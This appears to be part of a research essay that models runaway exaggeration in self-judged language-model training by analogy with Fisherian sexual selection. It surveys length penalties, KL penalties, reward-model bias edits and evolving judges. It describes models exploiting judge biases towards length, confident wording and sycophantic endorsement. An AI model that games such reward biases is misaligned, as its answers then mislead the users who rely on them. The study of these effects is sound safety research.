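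None of these studies tracks several style features, in both the answers and the judge, across self-judged runs that differ only in seed. With such runs, the index that Uyeda and colleagues used for birds could distinguish chance from a shared bias. Each run's final judge would choose between answers from run A and run B. If each judge picks its own run's answers 70% of the time, the index is 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3, or 0.8, and the judges' preferences have diverged. The index is zero if both judges pick run A's answers 70% of the time, however different the answers look, or if both runs use the same frozen judge.

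A positive index could still come from judges that give higher scores to text they can easily predict. Researchers could check for this by giving each judge answers with more of its run's distinctive feature than the run itself produces. A judge that favours predictable text should score these answers lower than the run's own, while a judge whose preference could drive further exaggeration would score them higher.

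## What limits the trait: penalties and shrinking variety

A length penalty can stop answers from growing by offsetting the judge's preference for long ones. Growth can also stop without a penalty if the generator's answers become so alike that the judge has nothing to choose between, but the answers may by then be far too long.

### Staying close to the starting model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. Training then maximizes

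average of r − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where r is the reward. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the answers y that the generator writes. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the generator favours answers that the reference model rarely gives. DPO derives its own formula from this one, with the frozen copy as the reference model and the same β.

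At the best balance between reward and penalty, the probability of each answer is proportional to

π_ref(y|x)·e^(r/β)

Suppose the reference model's answer lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 words, and the judge adds 0.05 points for every hundred words. The average length then shifts by V × 0.05/β, where V is the variance in length and β is the strength of the penalty, and the spread stays the same. With length measured in hundreds of words, V is 1, so if β is 0.1, the average answer grows by 50 words and then stops growing.

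The penalty for a shift of size d is β·d²/(2V), so it pulls the average back with a force of (β/V)·d. This has the same form as the cost in Lande's model, with c = β/V. But here the optimum θ is the starting model's average length, whether or not that length was useful. The penalty can also be too weak if the judge changes. In this example, the average length runs away if the judge's bonus rises by more than 0.1 points for each hundred words that the average gains.

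Iterative DPO usually makes the latest model the new reference at the start of each round, which resets the penalty to zero. With a constant judge, the answers in the example would then grow by 50 words every round, or 500 words after ten. After t rounds, the probability of an answer is proportional to π₀·e^(tr/β), where π₀ is the original model. A single run with a penalty of β/t gives the same result, so ten rounds at 0.1 allow as much drift as one run at 0.01.

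*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) also distinguishes a fixed reference from an updated one. In the training model, an updated reference lowers the response rate g and adds nothing to c.

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that each round of iterative DPO brings the generator closer to the model that the preferences favour. This helps if the preferences are sound, but a constant bias towards length would move the generator towards longer outputs just as steadily. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) adds that errors in one round's preferences may build up, because they affect the next round's reference model and therefore its objective.

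Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, come close to testing this. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and ran rounds of DPO that always preferred the latest model's answers to the original model's. When each round continued from the previous round's model and used it as the reference, the trait strengthened or held steady in most settings. In some runs it rose to its maximum. When each round started again from the original model, the trait mostly held steady or faded. It grew in only one configuration and stopped growing after the second round.

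Restarting changed both the initial weights and the reference, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also cannot test coupling, because a fixed rule chose the winners. Roe and colleagues suggest that extreme traits would limit their own growth by making answers less coherent. In one DPO run they examined, the average sentence became drastically shorter by the fourth round. A judge that noticed this would be less likely to prefer such answers, but the rule in this experiment preferred the newest answers regardless of how they read.

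### Charging for length

A KL penalty resists every change to the generator, including improvements. A length penalty is narrower. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, added one to a form of self-judged training that needs no marking scheme. Their judge scores an answer by how much the last round of DPO raised its probability:

r = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

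As in Yuan and colleagues' method, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt form a pair. In the first round, the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted a charge for length:

r_LR = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − α·|y|

where |y| is the number of characters. They searched for the α that brought the average gap closest to zero. At α = 0.023 the gap was −21, so the winners were very slightly shorter than the losers. At that rate, an answer with 100 extra characters needs 2.3 more points to draw level.

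This penalty changes which answers form a pair, whereas the one Liu and colleagues used to keep answers near 2,000 characters is part of the DPO formula. When the penalty acts on the pairs, researchers can find a good setting by searching over scored answers, which takes little compute, instead of training the model repeatedly.

A fixed penalty per character pushes equally hard at every length, whereas the penalty in Lande's model pulls harder the further the trait has moved. If a is the constant push from the per-character penalty, selection on length becomes S = b·y − a. In the training model, with no other penalty, S is then multiplied by 1 + gbk every round, whatever the value of a. When the coupling is positive, answers lengthen at increasing speed if the penalty is too small. If it is too large, they shorten at increasing speed, because the judge's taste for length falls along with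 the length.

Only a penalty that keeps matching the judge's preference prevents both. Chen and colleagues' procedure searches for α again in every round, so the penalty can rise if the judge's preference for length grows. The full method raised the length-controlled win rate by 8.0 points for one starting model and 9.4 for another. It also mixed some of the original preference data into each round, so the penalty alone may not account for those gains.

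### Side effects of a length penalty

A penalty that reduces length may also change other features of the answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps against a frozen reward model, with a weak KL penalty. They subtracted λ points for every hundred tokens and tested three values of λ, each with four random seeds.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
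|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Correct on MMLU (multiple choice) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Right answers that turned wrong after an objection | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The model became more confident while getting more open questions wrong. Its stated confidence also became a poorer guide to accuracy, as the chance that it was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. The multiple-choice test showed none of this damage. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed close to those of the original model, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the damage.

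Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that blocking one feature redirects training towards another that the reward model also favours. They argue that this happens because reward models tend to give higher scores to confident wording, and a length penalty discourages the hedges that would temper it. They did not measure whether the trained model relied more on confident wording to earn reward. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so the results show the harm more clearly than its cause. The four runs at λ = 8 also varied, with a 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy from 29% to 52%.

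Selection on two ornaments at once could produce a similar effect, although this comparison is not a published result. Suppose that hens favour both long tails and large crests. Extending Lande's equation to two ornaments gives

Δtail = ½(G₁S₁ + C·S₂)

Δcrest = ½(G₂S₂ + C·S₁)

where S₁ and S₂ are the pushes on the tail and the crest, G₁ and G₂ are their genetic variances, and C is the genetic covariance between them. Let both variances and both pushes be 1. If genes for long tails tend to go with small crests, so that C is −0.5, each ornament grows by 0.25 a generation. Now suppose that predators begin to catch long-tailed cocks and reduce S₁ to zero. The tail shrinks by 0.25 a generation, and the crest grows by 0.5, twice as fast as before. The hens' taste for crests has not changed. The push on tails had been holding crests back.

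If C were +0.5, the same predators would slow the crest's growth from 0.75 to 0.5. The side effect therefore depends on how the ornaments are linked in the males, and testing the hens' preferences could not reveal that link.

For features that follow bell curves, Lamparth and colleagues derive equations of the same form, with 1/β in place of ½ and the covariance among the reference model's answers in place of C. They use these equations to prove a limit on testing. They construct four reference models and apply the same corrected reward model to each. The correction succeeds with one. With two others, it shifts the problem to another feature, though overall quality still improves in one of these cases. With the fourth, it lowers quality without such a shift. Any test that scores a fixed set of answers gives identical results in all four cases. Telling them apart requires measuring what the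 trained model writes, including features that the correction did not target.

A length penalty might also affect sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts, so penalizing length could favour endorsement. In the training experiment, however, how often the model gave way to objections did not change significantly.

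### Removing a bias from the reward model

Developers can also edit the reward model. In the training model this lowers the preference y once, without adding a force that holds it down afterwards. *One Bias After Another* applies to length the method already described for agreement with users, deleting one direction in the reward model's internal activity. The researchers average the activity for long correct answers, subtract the average for short correct answers to the same questions, and scale the difference to a length of 1 to get a direction p. They then replace each activity vector h with

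h − (p·h)·p

which removes whatever part of h lies along p. The reward model needs no retraining.

The main test used school maths questions. The table shows how often each reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, first when the correct answer was concise and then when it was wordy.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Wordy, before | Wordy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
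| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The four newer models had been marking down correct answers for being wordy. The edit recovered much of that loss for three of them and left their scores on concise answers almost unchanged. The gain for the fourth, Skywork-Llama-8B, was small enough to be chance. DeBERTa fell from 83.7% to 46.6% because it had been picking the wordy correct answers for their length. It was already guessing on concise answers, so it had no ability on these questions for the edit to damage.

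Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. DeBERTa and the AllenAI model dropped the most, by about two points each.

The same method can remove a bias against hedging. Before the edit, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and afterwards the penalty almost disappeared. Removing the preference for answers labelled with high confidence worked less well. The correlation between a model's preferred label and its own accuracy rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but fell from 0.27 to 0.10 for the AllenAI model and from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Those two models had been using the labels sensibly, so the edit removed useful information along with the bias. Removing only half of the component kept or improved the correlation in both.

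Agreement with users was even harder to isolate. When the AllenAI model had got a maths question wrong and a user suggested the correct answer, the model gave the right answer 96% of the time before the edit and 28% after it. The edit also made the model give way to wrong suggestions more often on maths questions it had got right.

Lamparth and colleagues retested the length edit alongside an earlier correction by Huang and colleagues, which fits a curve of reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it. Each of the five reward models chose the best of 64 answers to each prompt. With all prompts pooled, the earlier correction cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04, but among answers to the same prompt, the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

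Training and best-of-N sampling compare answers to the same prompt, so the second figure matters more. A judge might give higher scores on questions that need long answers, even if length doesn't affect its scores within any single question. Subtracting the pooled trend would then add a length penalty where there was no bias before. After this correction, the AllenAI model chose correctly 67.9% of the time on maths questions, down from 71.5%.

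The length edit did better, reducing the correlation within prompts to 0.04. In length-controlled comparisons, the edited models' choices beat the originals' for four of the five models, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%. The edited AllenAI model's choices won only 46.2% of the time. Several of the edit's developers ran this comparison, though they also reported the unfavorable result.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference training. In five of them, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of the five this appeared only in these retests. None reported enough measurements to show that a bias had gone without another feature growing in its place. The reward models in the retests were all frozen, but in self-judged training the judge's weights change each round, so developers would probably need to find the direction p again after each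 round.

### When selection uses up variety

Selection on a trait tends to remove the differences it acts on. This leads to a puzzle in biology called the lek paradox. A lek is a place where males gather to display and females choose a mate who gives them nothing except genes. If females favour the same feature for many generations, nearly all males should come to carry the same genes for it, and choosing would then bring no better genes than mating at random. Yet biologists still see females choosing among males that differ.

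Several explanations may be right at once. Mutation keeps creating new differences. Locke Rowe and David Houle proposed in 1996 that ornaments depend on a male's overall condition, which depends on a large share of his genes, so mutations almost anywhere can make some males' ornaments better than others'. In 1982 W. D. Hamilton and Marlene Zuk suggested that brightly colored males are those that resist parasites. Parasites keep evolving ways around that resistance, so the best genes keep changing. Female choice may also be too weak to use up the variation. If an ornament only makes sons attractive, without indicating better genes for survival, there may be no paradox.

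Language models have no mutation to replace lost variety. Still, answers might keep varying in length for longer than they keep varying in their use of a stock phrase. As in Rowe and Houle's argument, length depends on many things, since examples, caveats, repetition and closing summaries all lengthen an answer.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when nothing replaces the variety. In their model of training, a generator produces K outputs and a user picks one, with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the output's reward. The next generator trains only on the picks. The preference never changes. They prove that

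next average of e^r ≥ current average + ((K − 1)/K)·Var(e^r)/e^(r*)

where Var is the variance and r* is the highest reward that the first generator can reach. The more the outputs differ in reward, the larger the guaranteed gain. But the average of e^r can never exceed e^(r*), so the gains over all rounds have a finite total. The variance must therefore shrink to zero. In the end, the generator produces only the highest-reward outputs that were available at the start, in their original proportions. Outputs can still differ from one another, provided that their rewards are equal.

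Suppose that 20% of a generator's answers contain a flourish that doubles e^r, and that K is very large. The odds of a flourish then double every round, so its share rises from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and 89%. The growth speeds up slightly and then slows, even though the preference stays constant. The share approaches 100% whether or not the flourish helps anyone. Ferbach and colleagues found in image experiments that this kind of loop amplifies biases in the reward.

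Adding older data to each round limits the exaggeration. If, in the example, half of each round's training data comes from the original generator, the share of flourishes settles at about 37%. The original data act as a penalty on the trait by pulling its share back towards 20%. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that training on such a mixture keeps the generator within a bounded distance of the reference data while still raising the reward above its starting level.

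*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends this analysis to users whose preferences change along with the generator, a case closer to Fisher's process. It lists drifting preferences and collapsing diversity as the main risks, and treats reference data as a stabilizer here too. It also gives a method for choosing which reference data to add, and how much, to steer the outcome.

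Ferbach and colleagues assume that each generator learns the distribution of its training data exactly, and their results describe the long run. Over a few rounds, variety may increase. In Roe and colleagues' DPO runs, answers at first became less predictable as the trait strengthened, and variety fell only in runs where the answers became badly incoherent. Sarr's small system, however, had lost nearly all its variety by the third round.

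In the training model, a trait changes by gS each round, so it stops changing if either g or S reaches zero. A penalty that grows with the trait can bring S to zero, at the point where the penalty balances the judge's preference. If variety runs out, g falls to zero and the trait stays at its current level, which could be far beyond the useful one, even though S may still be large and the judge may favour the trait as strongly as ever.

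Lack of variety also weakens later attempts at correction, because a length penalty works only if some answers are shorter than others. By the Price equation, if the standard deviation of length falls from 100 words to 10, the same strength of selection per word moves the average only a hundredth as far in either direction. Developers can restore variety with answers from an older model, as the July 2026 forecasting project did. But the answers will then start growing again if the judge still favours length and no penalty outweighs that preference.

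## What limits the preference: costs of choosing and checks on the judge

Penalizing the trait does not change the preference. In Lande's model, choosy hens are at no disadvantage, so nothing acts on the preference directly. In nature, choosy hens often are at a disadvantage. A hen that inspects ten cocks before mating uses more energy than one that accepts the first, and predators have more chances to catch her. Any such disadvantage, however small, changes where the trait and the preference end up. A model that judges its own answers faces no comparable disadvantage unless developers create one.

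### What a small cost does

Suppose that hens do best by mating at random, and that selection pushes their average preference back towards zero with a force of d·y, where d is the strength of the cost. The preference responds in proportion to H, its genetic variance. Tails also get slightly shorter, because genes for a strong preference tend to occur with genes for long tails. Lande's two equations become

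Δz = ½(G·S − B·d·y)

Δy = ½(B·S − H·d·y)

At equilibrium both brackets are zero. Multiplying the first by B and the second by G, then subtracting, gives

(GH − B²)·d·y = 0

GH is larger than B² unless the genetic correlation is perfect, so y must be zero. Then S is also zero, and z equals θ. The line of equilibria has shrunk to a single point, where hens have no preference and tails are the best length for survival. The size of d affects how fast the population gets there, but not where it ends up.

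In the earlier example with B = 0.4, where choosing had no cost, tails ended up 10 units above the optimum. If H is 1 and d is 0.01, a tenth of the cost on the trait, tails in the same example peak at about 3.7 units above the optimum after some 80 generations, fall to 1.1 by generation 200 and eventually return to the optimum. A biologist observing the population at generation 80 would still find exaggerated tails and choosy hens.

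Cameron, Day and Rowe (2003), in *Sexual conflict and indirect benefits*, explain why the preference cannot last. At equilibrium, cocks of average tail length have the highest fitness. Those with longer tails get more matings, but their lower survival outweighs the gain. A choosy hen's sons therefore do no better than the sons of a hen that mates at random, and choosing lowers her own fitness.

The equilibrium can still have long tails if some choosiness benefits the hen. If long-tailed cocks feed their chicks better, for example, the best preference might be some value y₀ above zero. Selection would then hold the preference at y₀ and the tail at θ + (b/c)·y₀. This is why Mead and Arnold say only that the equilibrium "sometimes" has no exaggeration.

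A cost on the preference also makes runaway harder to start. In the equations above, the equilibrium becomes unstable roughly when

bB > cG + dH

With B = 0.6, the trait and preference run away when choosing has no cost. They still leave the equilibrium if the cost, d, is below about 0.02, but not if it is higher. This fits *Runaway Sexual Selection* by Hall, Kirkpatrick and West, which uses more general models that allow many forms of mate choice. In those models, direct selection on the preference makes runaway less likely but does not rule it out.

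Even then, tails may oscillate instead of growing endlessly. With B = 0.6 and d = 0.01, they lengthen, shorten past the optimum and lengthen again over about 500 generations, and the swings keep getting wider. Kuijper and colleagues describe a version of the Fisher process in which such swings settle into a permanent cycle when the costs of both ornament and choice are small.

### How a costly preference can survive

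Pomiankowski, Iwasa and Nee showed in 1991 that a costly preference can persist if mutations shorten tails more often than they lengthen them. Such a bias is plausible for an elaborate ornament, which random changes are more likely to spoil than improve. If mutation shortens the average tail by w each generation, the equation for Δz gains a term −w, and the equilibrium preference becomes

y = 2wB / [d·(GH − B²)]

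With B = 0.4 and both w and d at 0.01, the preference settles at about 0.95 and tail length at 1.7 above the optimum. Mutation keeps the average tail slightly shorter than hens currently prefer, so cocks with longer tails leave more young than average. A choosy hen's sons inherit that advantage, which makes up for the disadvantage of being choosy.

A higher cost of choosing changes how choosy hens benefit. With d at 0.1, the preference is only about 0.1 and tails are slightly below the optimum for survival. Choosy hens then have sons that survive better because their tails are closer to that optimum. Cameron and colleagues argue that this is a preference for good genes, although biologists often call the model Fisherian.

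Migration can have the same effect as biased mutation. *Sexual Selection and the Evolution of Costly Female Preferences* (Day, 2000) models a species whose best tail length varies from place to place. Migrants carry genes suited to the place they left, so local males never quite reach the local optimum. Selection on tails therefore never stops, and it keeps changing the hens' preference through the genetic covariance. In the model, hens favour longer tails in some places and shorter tails in others, even when the average preference across the range is zero.

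Mead and Arnold describe a 1998 model by Pomiankowski and Iwasa in which several ornaments, and the preferences for them, can cycle endlessly, with each ornament growing for a time and then shrinking. The cycles depend on how survival changes with ornament size. For example, survival may barely change near the optimum size and then fall steeply farther from it. Populations that start in different conditions can follow different cycles, which might explain why related species of newts, jumping spiders and displaying birds look so different. Mead and Arnold suggest following natural or experimental populations to see whether their ornaments grow and shrink in this way.

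Choosiness can survive much higher costs when its target keeps changing. In *Beauty beacon*, Ryabko, Vaca and Pazoca (2023) simulated males with 100 features in most runs, each either present or absent. Choosy females picked the male closest to an ideal that all of them could see and that occasionally changed at random. Choosiness spread even when it killed more than 25% of choosy females before they bred, and once common it persisted even when it killed more than 35%. Males never became uniform, because each change of ideal favoured different features. Ryabko and colleagues don't consider such costs realistic, and use them only to show how strong the effect is. They note that a realistic mutation bias can sustain choosiness only when its cost is very small.

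All of the exceptions so far treat the cost of choosing as fixed. In *Mate-sampling costs and sexy sons*, Kokko, Booksmythe and Jennions (2015) instead derived it from how females find mates. For example, holding out for a long-tailed cock would cost a hen more where such cocks are rare. With the cost derived this way, a costly preference could persist with or without biased mutation.

### The dispute over indirect selection

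The cost of choosing matters less if the benefits inherited by a hen's young are large. Biologists disagree about how large they usually are. Kirkpatrick and Barton (1997), in *The strength of indirect selection on female mating preferences*, derived a formula for preferences that favour males of high overall fitness. The preference changes each generation by

½ · ρ · r · h_T · h_P² · √G_W

standard deviations. Here ρ is the correlation between a female's preference and her mate's ornament, and r is the genetic correlation between ornament and fitness. The heritabilities of ornament and preference are h_T² and h_P², and G_W is the genetic variance in fitness. Each factor except the last is at most one, so one weak link makes the whole product small. Even with both correlations set to one, Kirkpatrick and Barton estimated that the change was unlikely to exceed 0.035 standard deviations. They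 argued that direct selection can be more than ten times as strong, though they also said that only more data could decide the question.

Fry's *A reexamination of theoretical arguments* (2022) checked that comparison against measured rates of evolution. Mammals that had colonised new areas within the past 300 years had the fastest average, 0.015 standard deviations per generation. Mammals since the last ice age averaged 0.00015, and older fossils averaged less than 0.00001. A change of 0.035 is therefore fast, and even a hundredth of it would exceed the fossil averages.

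However, strong selection can leave almost no net change in a trait if it holds the trait near its best value or reverses from year to year, so slow evolution does not prove that selection is weak. Fry's figures undermine Kirkpatrick and Barton's evidence, but they do not show that the costs of choosing are usually small.

Cameron and colleagues give a different reason why indirect selection is weak. In the equation for Δy, selection on the trait is multiplied by B and selection on the preference by H. Since B is usually smaller than H, equally strong selection has less effect through the indirect route. Fry replies that nothing makes selection on the two equally strong, because tails and preferences are very different traits. Fry also points out that a direct benefit depends on a chain of causes too, since a hen must pick the right male and his ornament must reflect the care he will give.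 Biologists usually represent that chain with one number, which makes direct selection look simpler but doesn't make it stronger.

According to Fry, whether direct or indirect benefits matter more depends on the species. Direct benefits may dominate where males defend food or care for young, but indirect benefits are likely to matter at least as much where males offer only genes.

The two sides disagree mainly about preferences for healthy males, and much less about Fisher's process. When the only benefit is attractive sons and mutation has no bias, S is zero at equilibrium, so the indirect benefit B·S is zero however large B is. Fry accepts that this process is especially sensitive to the cost of searching for a mate.

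### Giving a judge something to lose

Nothing in Yuan and colleagues' training penalised the judge for overvaluing length. Developers could add a check that removes a fraction d of the gap between the judge's preference y and some outside standard y*. The training model then becomes

Δz = gS

Δy = kgS − d·(y − y*)

The system can settle only where the judge's preference y equals y* and the trait z equals θ + (b/c)·y*. With g = 1, b = 0.5, c = 0.1 and a coupling of 0.3, the push on the trait grew by 5% a round without the check. If y* is zero, a check that removes about 6% of the judge's excess preference each round is enough to prevent the runaway.

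A check on the judge works less well without a penalty on the trait. If c is zero, d must exceed 0.15 in this example to stop the growth. With d at 0.25 and a starting preference of 1, the preference fades, but by then the trait has risen by 5 units, and it stays there.

People can supply the outside standard. If developers train the judge on new human verdicts in every round, its preference moves towards that of the raters. The raters' preference for length is probably above zero, so answers would still become longer than is useful, but they would settle at a limit instead of possibly growing without one. With y* at 0.5, the trait in the example ends up 2.5 units too high.

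Developers can also test each new judge on human verdicts kept out of its training, and reject it if it does worse than the old one. This needs fewer labels, because the same examples can be reused for many rounds. But the test detects only biases that cause mistakes on those examples. If every test answer has between 100 and 300 words, a judge could start to favour 1,000-word answers without its test score falling.

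For some tasks, a program can provide a more stable standard. Tests on a piece of code give the same result whatever the style of its comments, and a proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. The generator's habits cannot shift these standards, so the coupling is zero. But a program checks only some qualities, so code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues illustrate this with two recent coding benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored higher on DeepSWE, which tests whether code works on tasks rewritten to prevent memorization, while Anthropic's Claude scored higher on FrontierCode, which assesses whether a project could accept the code.

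Replacing the judge from time to time resets its preference. Suppose there is no length penalty, the coupling is again 0.3, and developers bring in an outside judge with a preference of 1 every five rounds. Between replacements, the judge trains with the generator and its preference roughly doubles. Over the five rounds, the trait grows about 35% faster than it would if the judge's preference stayed at 1, but growth no longer accelerates from one replacement to the next. The new judge must be independent, however. Chen and Pan's refreshed judge was not, because it learned from its own labels. Zhou found that even judges from other model families can miss the same errors.

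### Judges that change on purpose

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of Cambridge and several partners, including Nvidia, describes a system that combines most of these checks and deliberately changes its judges. Its name refers partly to the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, from 1973, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. The rest comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement.

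The system edits the program around a language model, including the instructions and tools the model uses to write or judge, without retraining the model. An editing agent modifies copies of promising programs, and the search adds them to a family tree. Each program contains a worker, such as a proof writer, and a judge, such as a grader.

The search runs in stages.

1. Throughout a stage, one frozen judge scores every worker.
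2. Meanwhile, the search also produces rival judges and tests them on examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded.
3. At the end of the stage, a rival replaces the frozen judge only if it has a higher cautious estimate of accuracy on those examples. In a tie, the old judge stays.
4. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old judge and rescores programs when it needs them again.

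The cautious estimate is a low percentile of the range of accuracies that fit the results so far. At the fifth percentile, a rival that got 8 of 10 examples right would score about 0.53, while a judge that got 75 of 100 right would score about 0.67. The rival has the better record, but too little evidence to replace the judge.

These rules protect the standard by keeping the judge fixed within each stage, which makes the coupling zero. Between stages, a new judge can replace the old one only if it agrees better with outside evidence, and a worker's approval does not count. Iacob and colleagues also prove that if every estimate of a judge's accuracy on the examples is within η of the true value, the new judge can be at most 2η less accurate than the old one.

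When the researchers kept old scores in a control run, a new judge barely changed the ranking of programs; the rank correlation between the rankings before and after was at least 0.90. When they deleted the old scores, the ranking changed much more, though the most successful line of descent survived. Rescoring takes a lot of computation, so judge replacements become rarer as the search goes on. If the gaps between replacements double each time, rescoring takes at most twice as many evaluations as the search.

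The judge and worker still share a lot. In the two coding experiments, 83% and 90% of accepted edits changed code that both used. Iacob and colleagues see this as a benefit, since one edit can improve both roles. It may also couple the roles, much as shared weights do, because an edit that changes how a program writes may change how it judges. The outside examples are meant to catch such changes when they make the judge less accurate.

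### What the evolving judges achieved

The comparison in each case is a similar search whose judge never changes.

| | Fixed judge | Evolving judge, best result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, coding tasks passed | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot, coding tasks passed | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Olympiad proofs, average score out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |
| Research papers accepted by four model reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |

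The coding results are the most convincing, because programs checked the final code. The evolving reviewer supplemented the tests during the search. On DeepSWE, the fixed search eventually stopped finding better coders, while the search with the evolving reviewer continued to improve. On Polyglot, it scored slightly higher with 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens.

A standard can also change on a schedule, without any learned judge. In another experiment, agents designed rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the researchers gradually put larger obstacles in its path. They then tested the rewards on a new task, jumping. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five without.

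The proof results are weaker. The standard errors are about 0.4 points, so the gain could be due to chance. A hand-built pipeline scored 4.07 and earned full marks on more proofs (55.0% against 48.3%). When the researchers removed their own grader from the panel, the best evolved prover scored 4.03 and the hand-built one scored 4.08. The grader improved more clearly. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) reports that evolving graders were 9% more accurate on human-graded examples, and the later version of the paper reports that their search used a third of the resources of the fixed search.

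The largest gain, in paper writing, is the hardest to interpret. Most of it did not require a longer search, since an evolved writer reached 38.8% at about the same cost as the fixed search. But only language models reviewed the papers, so the writers may simply have learned what such reviewers rate highly. The fixed search also used a reviewer from the company Sakana AI that accepted only 1% of the resulting writer's papers. A judge that rejects almost everything gives the search little to select on, so a more lenient judge might have helped even without evolving.

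The reviewers also show how a held-out test can miss a bias. The fixed search selected a reviewer for its agreement with human decisions on human-written papers. That reviewer accepted the AI writers' papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. Its leniency towards AI writing had not lowered its test score, because the test contained no AI writing.

Iacob and colleagues responded by collecting the AI-written papers that a reviewer had accepted before it was replaced, and rewarding later reviewers for rejecting them as well as for agreeing with people on the original test. A reviewer that rejected everything would do badly on that test. The search selected a reviewer that accepted 32% of human papers and 29–31% of the AI writers' papers, and matched the human decisions 80% of the time.

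This removed the gap but not every error. People had accepted half of the human-written papers in the test, so the new reviewer was too strict with them, and it was less accurate than the lenient one. The method also assumes that the AI-written papers deserved rejection, which nobody checked. Equal acceptance rates would be the wrong goal if the two sets of papers differed in quality. Human verdicts on a sample of the generator's newest work would be a better standard.

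Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that tying every replacement to fixed examples prevents drift but also restricts the judge to what those examples can measure. They suggest keeping the examples as a safeguard while adding other goals, as they did with the AI-written papers. They describe their results as early and based on short searches. The experiments show that outside evidence can improve a changing judge's accuracy, but not that it would stop runaway exaggeration, because none of them measured a preference for length or any other feature of style.

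### Biased mutation in a generator

In birds, a preference that harms the chooser can survive if something keeps shrinking the preferred trait. The closest counterpart in a generator is a skill that training damages more easily than it improves, such as giving correct references or keeping a long argument consistent. If each round of training spoils a few references, answers with good references remain better than average, and a judge is still right to favour them. This would be a preference for quality, as in Cameron and colleagues' reading of the biological model. Training has no similar natural tendency to shorten answers. Long answers are easy to produce, and some training formulas lengthen answers whatever the judge prefers.

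Developers can also create a downward pull by mixing answers from an older, less wordy model into each round. These answers resemble Day's migrants, which bring in genes suited to other places. Whether they would maintain a preference for length depends on how the coupling works. Suppose the older answers lower the trait by 0.1 a round, d is 0.1, y* is zero, and the other values are as before.

If the older answers change only how the model writes, as biased mutation changes only tails, the judge keeps a preference of 0.3 and the trait settles 0.5 units above the useful level. If the judge's preference follows every change in the answers, including the change caused by the older ones, the preference disappears and the trait settles 1 unit below the useful level. A model that writes and judges with the same weights seems more likely to lose the preference, since training on older answers also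 changes the weights it judges with. Researchers could test this by training a model on older answers alone and measuring whether its preference for length falls.
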